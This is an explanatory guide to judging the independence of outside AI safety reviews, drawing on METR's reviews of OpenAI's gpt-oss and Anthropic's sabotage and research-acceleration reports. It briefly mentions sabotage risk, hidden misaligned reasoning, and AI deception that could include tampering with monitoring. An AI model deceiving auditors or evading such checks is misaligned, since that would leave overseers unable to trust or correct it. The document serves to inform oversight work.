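Waiting for an assessor need not delay an urgent warning, because a developer can warn the organisations at risk immediately and hold back its public claims about the model until someone has checked them. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so an assessor given access at the same time could have had at least a preliminary result ready. Anthropic suggested in its announcement that an independent body might eventually take over work on large cybersecurity projects. The same body could also test the next model that a developer calls too dangerous to release.

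## Judging whether a published report is independent

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published a review that OpenAI had to approve, five reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written, and its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A journalist could call any of them independent, but they support quite different conclusions. The details that distinguish them are mostly in opening notes, methods sections and footnotes.

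### Seven checks

The table lists the checks in the order that saves a reader the most time. The choice of questions comes first because it limits everything else. If nobody asked about a danger, full access and freedom to publish won't reveal it. Sorting verified claims from repeated ones comes last because it takes longest.

| Check | Where to look | What it suggests if the assessor doesn't say |
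|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | Scope or process section, and footnotes about changes to the scope | The developer probably chose them |
| What evidence did the assessor see? | Methods section or appendix, with model versions and dates | It may have seen only finished documents |
| Who could stop publication? | Note on independence, often at the top or in the first footnote | The developer may have had a veto |
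| What did the developer remove? | Redaction statement, or a list of evidence the assessor could not discuss | Something important may be missing |
| Who paid? | Conflict-of-interest statement, or the assessor's funding page | The developer may have paid, in money or free use of its models |
| Could the developer withdraw? | Terms of the project, and earlier announcements of who was taking part | Worse findings may never have appeared |
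| Which claims did the assessor verify? | The source of each figure, and wording such as "we reproduced" or "we were told" | The claim is still only the developer's |

If a report doesn't mention whether the developer had to approve it, that is evidence that the developer did, because assessors with good terms have reason to advertise them, though some may forget. Suppose that half of all outside reports need the developer's approval, and that assessors mention their terms 90% of the time when they don't need approval and 40% of the time when they do. If a report doesn't mention the subject, the chance that the developer had a veto rises from 50% to 86%. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as established auditing standards allow.

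A finding can rest partly on claims the evaluator verified and partly on claims it repeated from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it ran its own tests and also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A reader who trusts those measurements therefore also trusts OpenAI's answers to some extent.

### The gpt-oss review

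METR stated at the start of its gpt-oss review that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. OpenAI also set the scope and would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, proposed further tests or better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, and were practical within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should make it available for anyone to download.

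Much of the early evidence that OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers concerned o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. The reviewers received a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a version of o4-mini that OpenAI had already retrained to be as dangerous as possible. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

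Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore affect whether OpenAI decided a model had crossed its "High" danger threshold. An older version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

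OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted five of the six urgent ones and three of the other 11, for a total of eight. The difference may come from the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model was over the High threshold, and OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical dangers, but it did not share them.

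OpenAI's review of METR's text led to one material edit. In discussing these criteria, METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential. METR wrote that its conclusions did not change. Without METR's footnote disclosing the edit, readers would not know that the comparison concerned the one urgent request OpenAI had not fully met. They still can't tell how informative the comparison was.

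METR did not mention in the review who paid for it or whether OpenAI could have withdrawn. METR's general policy is to accept no money from developers. A developer that can refuse to approve a report also has little need for a right to withdraw.

METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method after outside criticism, but METR did not repeat the experiments, so the review is poor evidence that gpt-oss was safe to release. METR published it on 23 October 2025, when anyone could already download the model.

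### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, so it chooses the main claims that METR reviews. METR reviewed two reports on sabotage in full, but only some sections of Anthropic's broader reports from February and August 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. A request from the trust could have shown readers that someone other than Anthropic's management wanted the review.

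For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and provided further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that it thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

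METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times during that review. Revisions can correct mistakes but also erase the record of them. In 2026, METR began publishing its reviews in two versions. In March, it issued one review of the sabotage report that Anthropic had published on 11 February and another of a revised text METR received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences.

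METR did the same in May for the section of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In the original review, METR wrote that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

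Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher. Nine say no, one doesn't answer, and the company reports ten noes. If a fifth of all its staff thought the model could, nine people would all say no about 13% of the time, and ten people about 11% of the time, so the miscount barely changes how strong the evidence is. The small sample matters far more, because 50 people would all say no only about once in 70,000 surveys. But the miscount is still worth reporting, since a company that summarises one answer wrongly may have summarised others wrongly too.

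METR's updated review accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make and dropped the complaint about how Anthropic had presented the survey. METR recommends that people read the original. Anyone who read only the update would not learn about the miscount and would be relying on corrections that Anthropic had yet to publish. METR promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion.

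In the updated review, METR also noted that Anthropic's report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A reader who remembers METR's approval of the redactions in October 2025 might wrongly assume that METR approved these omissions too.

In November METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is more useful than a statement that important evidence is missing, because readers learn to adjust their estimates of the acceleration upward. They do not learn by how much, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from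 giving more detailed estimates.

In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This agreement could mean that the risk was low or that METR was reluctant to contradict a company it needed access from. METR's specific criticisms are better evidence of its independence than its overall verdicts, because a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have publicly reported the miscount or used the word "understates".

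### Criticising an argument and building a case

In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the company's argument for it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

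A reviewer who criticises a developer's argument checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. A serious gap leaves the conclusion unproven, though it may still be true. Even if the reviewer finds no serious gap, the conclusion is sound only as far as the developer considered the right dangers and supplied honest evidence. An assessor who builds a separate case has to choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it and reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the developer's argument.

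The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment mainly as a supplement to developers' own work that may help confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. An assessor who only confirms claims, however carefully, may never examine a danger that the developer left out.

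Criticism takes less work and can be quite effective. A reviewer can find a miscounted answer in an afternoon, but may need months and a lot of confidential data to find out how fast a company's research is moving. METR tried to find that out at Anthropic that autumn.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR worked on this assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR's evidence included scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the result, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself).

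Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and in a few cases withheld relevant data. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic heavily redacted before publication.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, which no outsider could have done without access.

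The 1.9 figure is METR's finding, but it relies on Anthropic's scores and choice of tests. METR saw sample tasks and answers, which gives some protection against a badly designed index. It also warned that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

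Anthropic's and METR's claims about how much AI sped up Anthropic's research can both be true, though readers could easily think they conflict. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR instead compared the pace with Anthropic's past pace, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the past pace. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twice. METR's criticism that the August report understated the acceleration doesn't depend on this calculation, because METR based it on a comparison of the report with its private version.

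The German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* attributes the estimate to most of the people on the project and mentions continuing disagreement within the team. Disclosing this is helpful because an assessor that reports only a single agreed number may make its evidence look clearer than it was.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. His agreement adds only a little support because the finding, though alarming, also describes a company whose products are improving unusually fast, and METR published it in the month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but neither investors nor other readers can examine the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz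 suggested that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor with "black-box" access can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access includes some of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" access includes all of them.

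| Level | Typical access | What a reader may conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box tests of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
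| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access for months, with unredacted safety arguments, sample logs, computing records and staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access for years, with authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
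| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to its commitments even if it was trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. The levels are a proposal, and three of the paper's many authors work at METR, which readers might grade using these levels.

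By these descriptions, the gpt-oss review falls below AAL-1. METR examined OpenAI's method, but AAL-1 requires an auditor to test the system.

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read unredacted arguments and obtained further internal evidence, which is typical of AAL-2. But METR mostly judged whether the evidence Anthropic presented supported its claims, while an AAL-2 auditor verifies most or all of a company's safety argument and bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence.

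METR's assessment of Anthropic's research comes closest to AAL-2. It took 11 weeks and drew on interviews and computing records, but it covered only one subject and did not examine whether Anthropic followed its safety procedures. Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 is designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditor, so readers of any of these documents have to assume that the developer supplied its data honestly.

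METR's permanent team at Anthropic could eventually reach AAL-3, but only if METR had authority to examine any system, process or decision and stayed for several years. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators keep inside the largest banks.

Assessors have also begun to set conditions for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* invited people to the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, where the network would release AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. METR had nearly three times as long at Anthropic. Time alone does not make an assessor independent, since a developer could allow 20 days and still insist on approving the report. Brundage and colleagues' levels also set conditions on the assessor's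 relationship with the developer. AAL-2 requires disclosed terms and cooling-off periods for staff, and AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the developer.

### When every check passes but the scope is too narrow

A report can pass all seven checks and still leave out a developer's more dangerous model. Suppose an assessor chooses its own tests of a developer's public chatbot, sees everything it asks for, publishes without approval or redactions, takes no money and verifies every figure, and the developer has no right to withdraw. Suppose the developer also has a more capable internal model, with fewer safeguards, that is permitted to change the code for its successor. Readers would learn nothing from the report about that internal model.

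Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. The error can also arise over time if the developer gives a model new tools or relaxes a filter after the test. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out long tasks. If a company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, a thief could run the model without the safeguards the assessor tested.

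Readers can check a report's scope by listing the models, uses and dates the assessor covered and comparing them with the claim they want to believe. METR's November review of the August risk report applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks before the review appeared. In the gpt-oss review, METR pointed out that OpenAI had asked only about attackers with limited resources. That excluded the danger that a biology company could retrain the model extensively and release the result for others to build on.

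The question a report answers can also be too narrow. Anthropic's February report addressed whether its models could automate research. METR objected in May that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do the work alone. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and its interviewees said the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, with little fully autonomous work. A reader who asked only whether Claude could replace Anthropic's researchers would have been reassured and missed the acceleration.
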